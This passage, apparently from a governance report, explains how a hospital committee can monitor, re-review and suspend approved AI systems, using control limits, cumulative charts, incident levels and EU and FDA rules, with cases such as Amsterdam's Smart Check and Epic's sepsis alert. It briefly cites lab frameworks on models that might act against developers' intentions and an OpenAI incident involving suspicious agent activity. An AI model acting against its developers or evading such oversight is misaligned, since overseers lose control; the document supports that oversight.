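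Committees should treat a new permission as a change even when the model stays the same. Connecting an agent to a mailbox lets it send messages, and removing a nurse's confirmation step lets the agent act unsupervised. Either can be a single setting that an administrator changes without thinking of the approval.

A vendor's silent update is the hardest change to handle because the hospital doesn't know there is anything to review. The contract should require notice, but the hospital also needs a way to find out for itself. It can store a few hundred old patient records and run them through the alert every night. The scores should be identical each time, so any difference means something has changed. If an update alters the score of one record in 50, a set of 100 records has an 87% chance of revealing it, and a set of 200 has a 98% chance. This works only for software that gives the same answer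 to the same input. With a chatbot, the hospital would have to track how often its answers are right.

When staff find a silent update, they should treat it as a new version that has been running without approval since the last night the scores matched. They can then check the alerts from the nights after that first.

### Changes approved in advance

A committee can decide on a change before it happens. EU law and US device regulation both let a system's maker plan some changes at the start.

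Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

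A hospital that makes a substantial modification itself, perhaps by retraining the alert on its own patients, takes on the provider's duties. Systems sold before the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and the act's recitals treat such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An update in 2029 could therefore bring an old alert under the act for the first time.

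The act also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment describes, among other things, how they will use the system, how often, whom it will affect and who will oversee it. If they consider that any of this has changed, they must update the assessment. The act sets no date for checking, so the duty depends on somebody noticing a change, such as a benefits office starting to score pensioners with a tool it assessed only for people of working age.

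In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Its guidance for AI devices recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker can then carry out those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan would need a new submission.

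For the hospital's vendor, such a plan might allow yearly retraining on data from more hospitals if each new version performed at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test cases. The vendor could follow this plan exactly and still release a version that is better on average across 50 hospitals but gives 30% more alerts on Ward 4. Meeting the terms of an FDA plan or the EU exemption does not show that four nurses can answer those alerts.

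The hospital can write its own plan for this. The committee might let the data scientist install a retrained version without a vote if it gives no more than 220 alerts a month on Ward 4's stored records, at least 28% of those alerts are correct, and it catches at least as many deteriorating patients as the approved version in every group the committee has named. (Choosing limits that won't be breached by chance alone is a separate statistical problem.) The data scientist would report each installation at the next meeting.

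Such a plan saves time only if committee members can tell what changes they are approving. A plan to "retrain as needed to improve performance" would permit almost any change, including one that improves average performance by performing worse for a small group. The plan shouldn't cover new purposes or wider permissions, because the committee has to decide whether it wants those changes at all.

### How AI laboratories decide that an old analysis no longer applies

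Between Risk Reports, Anthropic decides whether to publish a separate analysis mainly by comparing a new model with those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It publishes the analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all of them. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those earlier models, either by acting against its developers' intentions in high-stakes work or by automating research.

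OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires a new analysis when a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions makes the report on its capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If OpenAI had relied on its own monitoring to stop misuse, releasing the weights would remove that safeguard, because anyone could then run the model on their own computers.

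This is a good test for a hospital to copy because it starts with the old report, so a reviewer can check whether each reason for the original approval still holds after the change. But the result depends heavily on how people interpret "reasonably", and those who want to launch a new feature will tend to decide that the old report still applies.

Incremental updates also need a new analysis if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. A company can't know this without testing the update, and OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models derived from one below its High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain. Its newer governance framework partly addresses this problem. From time to time, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, and use the results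 to decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report. The hospital can use its stored records in the same way, running a quick test on every update to decide which ones need a full review.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the hospital lets one committee member approve any update that changes the number of alerts by less than 10%. The vendor releases eight updates over two years, and each adds 5% more alerts without finding any more deteriorating patients.

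| Updates since approval | Alerts a month | Change from previous version | Change from approved version | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | – | – | 140 |
| 1 | 210 | 5% | 5% | 150 |
| 2 | 221 | 5% | just over 10% | 161 |
| 4 | 243 | 5% | 22% | 183 |
| 8 | 295 | 5% | 48% | 235 |

All eight updates pass if the reviewer compares each one with the version before it. The ward then ends up with almost eight false alarms a day, and positive predictive value falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although nobody approved a system with that performance. Comparing each update with the version the committee approved would send the second update to a full meeting.

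Every change should therefore be measured against the last version the committee approved in full. A minor approval lets the ward use an update, but only a committee vote can make that update the new standard for comparison.

OpenAI and Anthropic use different baselines to judge how much a model has changed. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on a model by looking at how much the model's capabilities have changed since the last update. If it decides against an update, the next comparison still starts from the old report, so small gains add up until they matter. Anthropic decides whether an extra analysis is needed by comparing a new model with every model it has already analysed, including those covered only in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. A series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and each with its own system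 card, might therefore never trigger an extra analysis. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports should reveal the combined gain within months, which is one advantage of having scheduled reviews as well as reviews triggered by events.

Review boards lost some of that protection in 2018, when some studies stopped needing yearly renewal. Different board members can approve minor changes to the same study separately, and the renewal was when somebody looked at all the changes together. For studies that no longer need renewal, the board has to arrange that review itself.

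Different kinds of change are harder to add up because no single number covers them all. In one year the hospital might install an update that gives 5% more alerts, move the paper charts to the electronic system and start sending warnings to nurses' phones. Whoever approves a minor change should therefore first read the full list of changes since the last vote and ask whether the committee's original reasons would support the system as it now stands. The charter could also set a limit, such as five minor changes, after which the next one goes to the committee, however small.

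Having to explain changes later also discourages some of them. Karnofsky reports that when colleagues at Anthropic discussed loosening a protection against misuse, they often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update to a published report. Karnofsky found that this created pressure against changes that increase risk, but did not rule out any particular change. The hospital could get a similar effect by writing a one-line reason beside each entry in its list of changes.

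To apply the rule, the hospital needs earlier scores for comparison. The vendor may withdraw version 4.2.1 within a year, so the data scientist should save its scores for the stored patient records while it still runs. The ward's patients in 2029 may not resemble those from 2026, so at each renewal the hospital should collect a new set of records and run it through the version that the committee is about to approve.

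## Setting triggers from performance data and incidents

One of the event triggers in the hospital's approval record is "results outside the limits in the monitoring plan". Suppose that in May 2027 only 46 of Ward 4's 200 alerts are correct, instead of the usual 60 or so. The data scientist could call the committee's chair, look for a fault or wait for June's figures. The plan should settle in advance which to do, so for each measure it needs a baseline, a sample (which cases count, and over what period), a limit, a person to check any alarm and a deadline for passing it on.

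If nobody sets limits beforehand, the people who run the system will usually decide whether a result is bad enough to report, because they see it first. Ngwu advises hospitals to specify their criteria in advance and suggests several, including subgroup disparities and clinically important missed cases, but doesn't give numerical thresholds for any of them.

### What to measure

Positive predictive value is the easiest measure of the alert's accuracy to calculate, because staff only have to check the patients it flagged. But it would rise if an update made the alert fire only for the most obviously sick people, even though more patients would deteriorate without a warning. To count missed cases, staff have to list everyone who needed urgent treatment and find those who had no alert.

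Calibration is how closely a system's predicted risks match what happens. If a tool gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about ten of them should deteriorate. If 20 do, the tool may still rank patients correctly, but doctors who rely on its percentages will underestimate the danger. The alert's score of 0.65 isn't a 65% chance of deterioration, since only 30% of alerts are correct, but the hospital can still check whether patients with a given score deteriorate as often as patients with that score did in the trial.

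The override rate, the share of alerts that nurses dismiss, is available the same day. Because about 70% of alerts are false, a rate near 70% is healthy. If nurses dismissed 95%, they would act on only ten alerts a month and miss at least 50 of the 60 correct ones. A very low rate is also a bad sign, because nurses may be following the alerts without looking at the patient. The override rate therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit.

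Complaints and near misses (errors that could have harmed someone but didn't) are harder to interpret, because the count depends on how willing people are to report. Reports may increase after a training session because staff have become more willing to make them, or fall to zero because nurses have given up on reporting. Somebody should read every report and treat the count as a secondary signal.

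The baseline for any of these should come from the hospital's own patients. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review trials that show how much results vary between settings. At 12 English hospitals, software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the detection rate for adenomas, which can become cancerous, from 48.4% to 56.6%. In a Spanish screening programme, such software barely changed the detection of advanced growths (34.8% with it, 34.6% without). In stomach examinations, AI cut the share of missed tumours from 27.3% to 6.1% at a single centre, but a trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals found no significant improvement in detection. These differences are evidence against borrowing a baseline from the vendor or another hospital. The trials don't show how quickly performance declines, because they compared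 care with and without AI and didn't follow a system over time.

### How far a figure has to fall

A monthly figure varies by chance even if nothing has changed. For a baseline share *p*₀ and *n* cases, the usual lower control limit is

*p*₀ − *z* · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, and *z* is the number of standard errors the hospital will tolerate. With *p*₀ = 0.30 and *n* = 200, the standard error is about 0.032.

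| | Looser limit (*z* = 2) | Stricter limit (*z* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.235 (47 correct alerts or fewer) | 0.203 (40 or fewer) |
| Months below the limit if nothing has changed | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Months below it if the true value falls to 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| Months below it if the true value falls to 0.20 | 89% | 54% |
| False alarms from 40 independent measures | Nearly one a month | About one in 18 months |

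The hospital might well have 40 measures, for example four for each of its ten riskiest systems. If every crossing of the looser limit went to the committee, about 11 false alarms a year would fill nearly all of the 12 places left on its agenda. If the hospital used only the stricter limit, it would get no alarm in almost half the months after a fall to 0.20.

Suppose a fall to 0.20 happens about once every five years, or in one month out of 60. The chance of crossing the looser limit is 89% in that month and 2.3% in an ordinary month. An alarm at the looser limit would therefore be real about 40% of the time, and one at the stricter limit about 87% of the time. A 40% chance of a real problem justifies an afternoon of the data scientist's time, but probably not a committee meeting. Crossing the looser limit should therefore start a technical check, and crossing the stricter one should send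 the result to the committee. May's 46 correct alerts would start a check.

A measure that falls below the looser limit two months in a row should also go to the committee. If the true value has fallen to 0.20, this rule raises the chance of a referral within two months from 79% to 91%. Across 40 measures, it increases false referrals from about one every 18 months to one every 14, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

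These calculations treat the 40 measures as independent. If several rely on the same laboratory feed, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but more of them occur together. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 400 alerts. If the true value in the trial was 0.27, an unchanged alert would fall below the looser limit in about 13% of months.

The hospital should also calculate the figure for each ward separately. Suppose four wards have 200 alerts each, and one ward falls to 0.20 while the others stay at 0.30. The combined figure would be about 0.275 and would cross its own, stricter limit in only 7% of months, while the affected ward's figure would cross its limit in 54%.

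A control limit helps a committee decide whether a fall is due to chance, but not whether it matters. A national service with 20,000 alerts a month would cross the stricter limit at 0.290, a change too small for any nurse to notice. The committee should therefore also record the lowest value it would accept. If that value is 0.25, a monthly limit based on 200 alerts is a poor way to detect a fall to that level.

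### Catching a slow decline

A cumulative sum chart adds up small shortfalls from month to month. A hospital chooses a drop it wants to detect, such as from 60 correct alerts a month to 50, and takes the midpoint, 55. Each month it subtracts the number of correct alerts from 55 and adds the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero, so a run of good months can't offset a later decline. When the total reaches 20, the hospital reports it to the committee.

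| Month | Correct alerts out of 200 | 55 minus correct alerts | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 52 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 53 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 49 | 6 | 17 |
| 7 | 51 | 4 | 21 |

No month in the table crosses even the looser limit, but the running total passes 20 in the seventh month. If positive predictive value fell to 0.25 and stayed there, the running total would reach 20 after about five months on average, while a monthly result would take about 16 months to cross the stricter limit. If the alert's performance didn't change, the chart would give a false alarm roughly once in 45 years, or about once a year across 40 such charts.

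The last month on the chart with a total of zero is a reasonable guess for when the trouble began. Here that is month 1, so the data scientist can start by checking what changed soon after that. If the number of alerts varies a lot from month to month, the hospital should replace 55 with 27.5% of each month's alerts.

### Why the figures can mislead

Outcomes are often still unknown when the report is due. Suppose staff have reviewed only 150 of May's 200 alerts by then and found 45 correct. Dividing 45 by the 150 reviewed alerts gives 0.30, but dividing by all 200 gives 0.225, which would wrongly trigger a review. The delay is much longer for a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year, because it can't fully judge January's loans until the following January. In the meantime, it can monitor the data going into the model, such as the share of applications with no stated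 income. A change in that data is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that predictions have got worse.

Small groups of patients are also hard to monitor. A group with a tenth of Ward 4's alerts has only 20 a month, and the stricter limit for 20 alerts is slightly below zero, so the group could have no correct alerts for a month without crossing it. Over six months the group has 120 alerts and the stricter limit rises to about 0.17, but a fault that starts in January may then go unnoticed until June. The committee has to choose between speed and reliability, and for a group that did badly in the trial it should probably accept more false alarms to detect faults sooner.

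Hospitals may also hesitate to record ethnicity or other sensitive data for this purpose. The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act let deployers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain serious biases. The provision doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Deployers who rely on it must first establish that other data, including anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

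The hardest problem is that a useful alert changes the outcome it predicted. Suppose nurses respond so quickly that 15 of the 60 patients who would have needed urgent treatment within 24 hours no longer do. Those 15 alerts now count as false, so positive predictive value drops to 0.225 because the alert is working. Positive predictive value can also be too high if a doctor orders urgent treatment mainly because the alert went off.

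The silent trial avoided both effects because no nurse saw the alerts, so its 0.30 isn't strictly comparable with results from live use. Withholding a random sample of live alerts would give a fair comparison, but some sick patients would go without a warning. It would be better to have a clinician judge from the notes whether each patient was already deteriorating when the alert fired, and judge the trial's 400 alerts the same way. The committee should vote on any new baseline, because otherwise somebody could end an alarm by recalculating the baseline.

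### Who checks an alarm, and by when

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that people in these roles must also get appropriate resources, including access to information. On Ward 4, the manager could own the risk but shouldn't be able to dismiss an alarm alone. The data scientist could monitor the risk, the deputy data scientist could repeat the calculations, and the committee could oversee all three.

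| Measure on Ward 4 | Baseline | Technical check | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts in a month | 60 of 200 | 47 or fewer | 40 or fewer, 47 or fewer two months in a row, or a running total of 20 |
| Alerts dismissed in a month | 140 of 200 | 127 or fewer, or 153 or more | 120 or fewer, or 160 or more |
| Correct alerts in six months, for a group with a tenth of all alerts | 36 of 120 | 25 or fewer | 20 or fewer |
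| Complaints in a month | 4 | 9 or more | 11 or more |

(For a count such as complaints, the standard error is roughly the square root of the average, so here it is 2.)

The data scientist should produce the figures by the fifth working day of the next month and finish any technical check within another ten working days. The check should start with ordinary explanations, such as incomplete data, a new definition of a correct alert or an unannounced update. A result beyond the stricter limit should reach the chair within one working day, even if the check is unfinished. If the data scientist can't explain an alarm by the deadline, it should go to the committee anyway, because an open-ended investigation makes it easy to keep bad news off the agenda.

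After a single result below the looser limit, the data scientist can reasonably conclude that it was probably chance, and will often be right. They should still record that finding and the evidence for it. If the next three alarms on the same measure are also attributed to chance, a reviewer can then see that chance is no longer a likely explanation.

### Systems with no single accuracy figure

Suppose the hospital also runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions. A medically correct answer can still reveal someone else's details, so the hospital needs separate measures for accuracy, privacy and politeness. A person or a program has to score the answers on each one.

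In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes using other language models to judge a chatbot's answers. Each judge scores an answer on separate criteria, such as data protection and transparency, and the software combines the scores into a weighted total. Each criterion also has its own minimum, which matters because a good total can hide a low score. With five equally weighted criteria, a chatbot that scored 0.9 on four and 0.3 on privacy would still total 0.78.

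Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 annotated pairs of prompts and responses, covering five regulatory criteria. The models ran on a laptop, so no data had to leave the organisation. They filled in yes-or-no checklists, and their agreement with the annotations ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. Random answers would be right about half the time, so the weakest model seems to have been barely better than chance. No model was best on every criterion, and changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

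Errors of this size would hide most changes in a monthly figure. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's answers are unacceptable, and a judge is right 69% of the time about good and bad answers alike. The judge would flag about 33% of all answers, most of them wrongly. If the share of bad answers doubled to 10%, it would flag about 35%. The hospital would need about 5,500 answers a month for this rise to have an even chance of crossing the stricter limit. A careful person who read 200 randomly chosen answers would have a slightly better than even chance of noticing the rise.

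Larger models might do much better than the four in this test. The test also used stored examples, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect a decline in a live service. Dussert suggests sending an answer to a person when the judges disagree, but leaves testing this to future work. Judges that share a weakness could also all agree on the wrong score. Until a hospital has checked its judge against its own staff's decisions, it should use the judge to choose which answers people read first and base its limits on a random sample that people have scored.

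### Sorting incidents by severity

Some problems need a review before there is enough data for a chart. The patient-safety officer could sort incidents on the hospital's wards like this:

| Level | Example | Who hears, and when | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A nurse gets the same alert twice. | Ward manager, by the end of the shift | Only as part of a pattern |
| Near miss | An alert goes to the wrong ward, and a passing doctor notices the patient in time. | Patient-safety officer, next working day | Technical check |
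| Serious | A patient goes to intensive care after nobody answered a correct alert. | Chair and chief medical officer, same day | Always |
| Critical | A patient dies and the alert may have contributed, or alerts stop on every ward. | Chair and chief medical officer, at any hour | Always, at an emergency meeting |

Severity should depend on what could easily have happened as well as on what did. The patient in the near miss avoided harm by luck, and a similar incident could harm someone else. If the officer isn't sure which level applies, they should assign the higher one, which they can lower later with written reasons.

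A few events should go to the committee even if they couldn't have hurt anyone at the time, because they undermine the reasons for the approval. One is the alert ordering a blood test, which exceeds its permissions. Another is the alert staying off for a whole night without anyone noticing, which means either that nurses weren't using it or that the ward has no working check that it is on.

For minor incidents, the committee needs to set how many in a given period require a review. Suppose the ward averages 1.5 duplicate alerts a quarter. A threshold of three would be met by chance in about 19% of quarters, and a threshold of five in about 2%. The officer should count incidents with the same likely cause together, even if staff filed them under different headings. At OpenAI, the suspicious agent activity and the server crash that preceded the Hugging Face breach could each have looked like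 a minor fault, but they came from the same security tests.

OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as possible sources of an incident report. Its response plan sets out how staff decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. They then investigate the root cause, scope and impact. The company's public framework doesn't give the severity levels, so outsiders can't judge whether an event should have reached senior staff.

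### Warnings from outside

Rare faults are easier to find across many hospitals than in one. Ward 4 has 2,400 alerts a year. If one alert in 50,000 fails dangerously, the ward would have such a failure about once in 21 years, while a hundred similar wards would have about five a year between them. A failure at another hospital is therefore evidence about Ward 4, even if Ward 4's own figures look perfect.

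The hospital should name someone to read regulators' warnings, the vendor's safety notices and reports from other users. Within, say, five working days, that person should find out whether the hospital uses the same version of the system and whether it has the conditions that caused the failure, such as a particular brand of heart monitor. If both are true, they should send the warning to the committee as though the failure had happened on the hospital's own ward. If the vendor won't say what caused the failure, the hospital should assume it could happen there too.

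### When the law requires a report

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, including any relevant data that deployers supply. To give providers more flexibility, the 2026 amendments replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template. Hospitals still have to decide which of their own figures to monitor.

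Article 73 covers serious incidents. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the European Commission's draft guidance includes death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended article, under which the provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The latest permitted times are:

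- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

These periods run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider has to report sooner if it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it has to report as soon as it suspects a link. A committee that meets monthly could easily miss all three deadlines if it waited for its next meeting. The act allows an incomplete first report, so the provider need not wait for a full explanation.

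The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when somebody detected it, and when the maker realised it was reportable. The hospital should also log these dates separately, because a single "date of incident" wouldn't show who delayed. The Commission invited comments on the form and the draft guidance until November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had not yet issued the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in 2026 (*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

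If the hospital's alert counts as a medical device, these deadlines would apply only to breaches of fundamental rights obligations, because Article 73 limits AI Act reports to those. A finding that the alert illegally disadvantaged one ethnic group could therefore need an AI Act report, while a death after a missed alert would fall under device law, which has its own rules for deaths and injuries. Banks are in a similar position. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what they would have to report under the act in addition to their other duties.

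The start date for these duties isn't settled. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. The 2026 delay covers the act's third chapter, and these articles are in the ninth. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed chapter, so a provider could argue that no such system legally exists yet. That argument has some force, but a vendor that relies on it risks a penalty when complying would only require filling in a form.

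Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Article 55 requires them to do so "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the act required OpenAI to report the breach but may not require reports in future cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first test of enforcement. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

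Authorities use legally required incident reports to find out whether an AI system contributed to serious harm and whether other users are at risk. The committee holds an internal review to check whether its reasons for approving the system still hold, and near misses and staffing problems can affect those reasons even if no law requires a report. Suppose the alert correctly warned about a patient, but three nurses were doing the work of four and nobody came. The vendor might have nothing to report under the AI Act because the software worked, but the committee has to meet because the ward broke a condition of the approval.

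When OpenAI responds to an incident, it separately analyses whether the law requires a report, and a hospital should do the same. Neither this analysis nor the rest of the response should wait for the other. Fear of liability often delays reporting, but act legal notes that, according to the Commission, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

The two processes can conflict over evidence. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A vendor that installs a fix overnight may protect other patients but destroy the best evidence of what happened in the incident. The ward can usually avoid this conflict by turning the alert off, starting the extra checks by hand, and saving the software version, settings and logs before anyone repairs the system.

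## Reopening, restricting or withdrawing an approval

Once a ward has turned off a faulty alert and saved its logs, somebody has to decide whether to turn it back on. Without a procedure, the people who run the system usually decide, and they may turn it on after the first plausible repair. Sometimes nobody decides, and patients go without its warnings for months. In a reconsideration, the committee decides formally and on a timetable.

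| Step | Who does it at the invented hospital | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a reconsideration | Any committee member, the chief medical officer or the patient council. A result beyond the monitoring plan's stricter limit starts one automatically. | Any time |
| Suspend the system, if waiting is too risky | Nurse in charge, patient-safety officer, committee chair or chief medical officer | At once |
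| Gather the evidence | Deputy data scientist and a clinician from another ward | Five working days |
| Vote to continue, modify, restrict, suspend or withdraw | Committee | Ten working days |
| Replace the approval record | The administrator drafts it and the chief medical officer signs | Next working day |
| Check the restart test | Someone the new record names | The date in the new record |

### Reviews that outsiders can force

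A system's managers have little reason to ask for a review, because it makes work for them and they might lose the system. Liu and Liu therefore proposed in November 2026 that every approval of consequential AI in patient care should name somebody outside the deploying team who can force a formal reconsideration. This could be a patient council, an ethics committee or the hospital's safety office. The approval would also set out the grounds for demanding a review, the evidence required and the possible outcomes. For systems that carry high stakes or that patients can't avoid, Liu and Liu would also let representatives of the people affected require a review or pause the system, though a single patient couldn't veto a service that others use.

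Nobody has tested the proposal, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that requirements like these may delay useful systems and tire out participants. A council that dislikes AI in general could also demand a review every month. To limit this, the hospital can require new evidence for a second demand within six months.

In Amsterdam, a body of this kind could only advise. Since 2019, the city had been designing Smart Check, an algorithm to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved the project, but the Participation Council, a group of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected fundamental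 rights and "should be discontinued". It also thought the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

Two months later, the city's own tests showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Staff adjusted the training data until the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. They then ran a pilot on live applications from April to July 2023, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. Over nearly 1,600 applications, Smart Check flagged more people, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The team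 wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. One of the city's welfare advisers has since said that Amsterdam will no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

Twenty months passed between the council's letter and the decision to stop. If the council had been able to force a review, the city would have had to answer its objections before the model scored any live applications, though it might still have gone ahead. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, which is a good reason to let such a body force a review but not to give it a veto.

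### Stopping the system before the committee meets

A committee may need days to meet, so its charter has to let someone stop the system before then. The University of Michigan's hospital used an alert from the software company Epic for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Karandeep Singh, the head of the hospital's committee, told Piatek (*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*) that the alert warned staff whenever the model put a patient's chance of developing sepsis within six hours at 6% or more. In spring 2020, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

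Wong and colleagues later compared alerts at 24 hospitals three weeks before and three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

It isn't clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, calls them spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues, who also included Singh, did not measure accuracy, but they point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and would have set off more alerts anyway. The committee could act without settling this, because nurses couldn't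 keep up with that many alerts, correct or not.

Anyone who orders an interim suspension should therefore have to give a written reason, but not identify the cause of the problem. At the hypothetical hospital, the person who stops the alert gives the reason by the next working day and faces no penalty if the alert turns out to be sound. The committee must meet within ten working days. If it doesn't, the alert stays off and the question goes to the hospital's board. A partial suspension, such as turning the alert off only at night, is often enough.

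In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues also recommend that hospitals give frontline staff a permanent, easy way to report concerns that can lead to a formal committee review, and that they tell whoever reported a problem what came of it. Nurses who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

### Stop unless safe, or run unless unsafe

The committee may still not know what went wrong when it meets, so its charter has to specify who bears the burden of proof. The charter can require the system's supporters to show that the system is safe before it runs again, or its critics to show that it is unsafe before it is stopped.

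Which rule is better depends on the system. Suppose a sound system provides a benefit of *B* a day over the fallback, a faulty one does net harm of *H* a day, and *q* is the chance that the trigger reflects a real fault. The expected daily loss is *qH* if the system runs and (1 − *q*)*B* if it stops, so stopping is better when *q* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). Under the hospital's monitoring plan, an alarm reflects a real fault about 40% of the time at the looser limit and about 87% of the time at the stricter one.

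| Harm of a faulty system | Stop if the chance of a fault is above | Alarm at the looser limit | Alarm at the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a sound system's benefit | 91% | Run | Run |
| Equal to the benefit | 50% | Run | Stop |
| Four times the benefit | 20% | Stop | Stop |

This assumes that the investigation will take equally long whether the system is on or off, which is probably wrong. Managers who want their system back will look for the fault quickly, but nobody is in a hurry while it is still running. If an inquiry takes five days with the system off and 30 with it on, and the daily harm from a faulty system equals the daily benefit of a sound one, stopping the system is better whenever the chance of a fault is above 14%. This difference in speed is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the system's supporters, who also hold most of the evidence.

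However, the hospital's looser limit produces about 11 false alarms a year across its ten riskiest systems. If each false alarm stopped a system for five days, patients would lose about 55 days of working software a year. Under such a harsh rule, managers will also ask for limits that are hard to reach, and nurses who like the alert may not report a fault that would get it suspended.

Switching off a useful system can also lead to deaths. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes TREWS, another sepsis alert. When clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody addressed the alert in time. If the quick response caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death a month at a hospital with 30 such patients a month. Other factors may explain some of the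 difference, because clinicians chose which alerts to act on.

Epic's alert was much weaker. The same review reports an outside test in which the alert caught a third of sepsis cases and 12% of its warnings were correct. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the alert was no more accurate than a coin toss on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The 2020 pause therefore probably did patients little harm, though the hospital didn't have these results at the time.

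A committee deciding whether to withdraw an approval should compare the system with whatever would replace it. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that stopping was itself a decision to return to a biased process, according to the Pulitzer Center. Berkers has a point, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases. But Smart Check had turned out no better than the caseworkers, so the city lost little by stopping it. De Koning conceded that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating.

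OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The decision, which concerned development rather than deployment, required evidence that the system was below that level, not proof that it had reached it.

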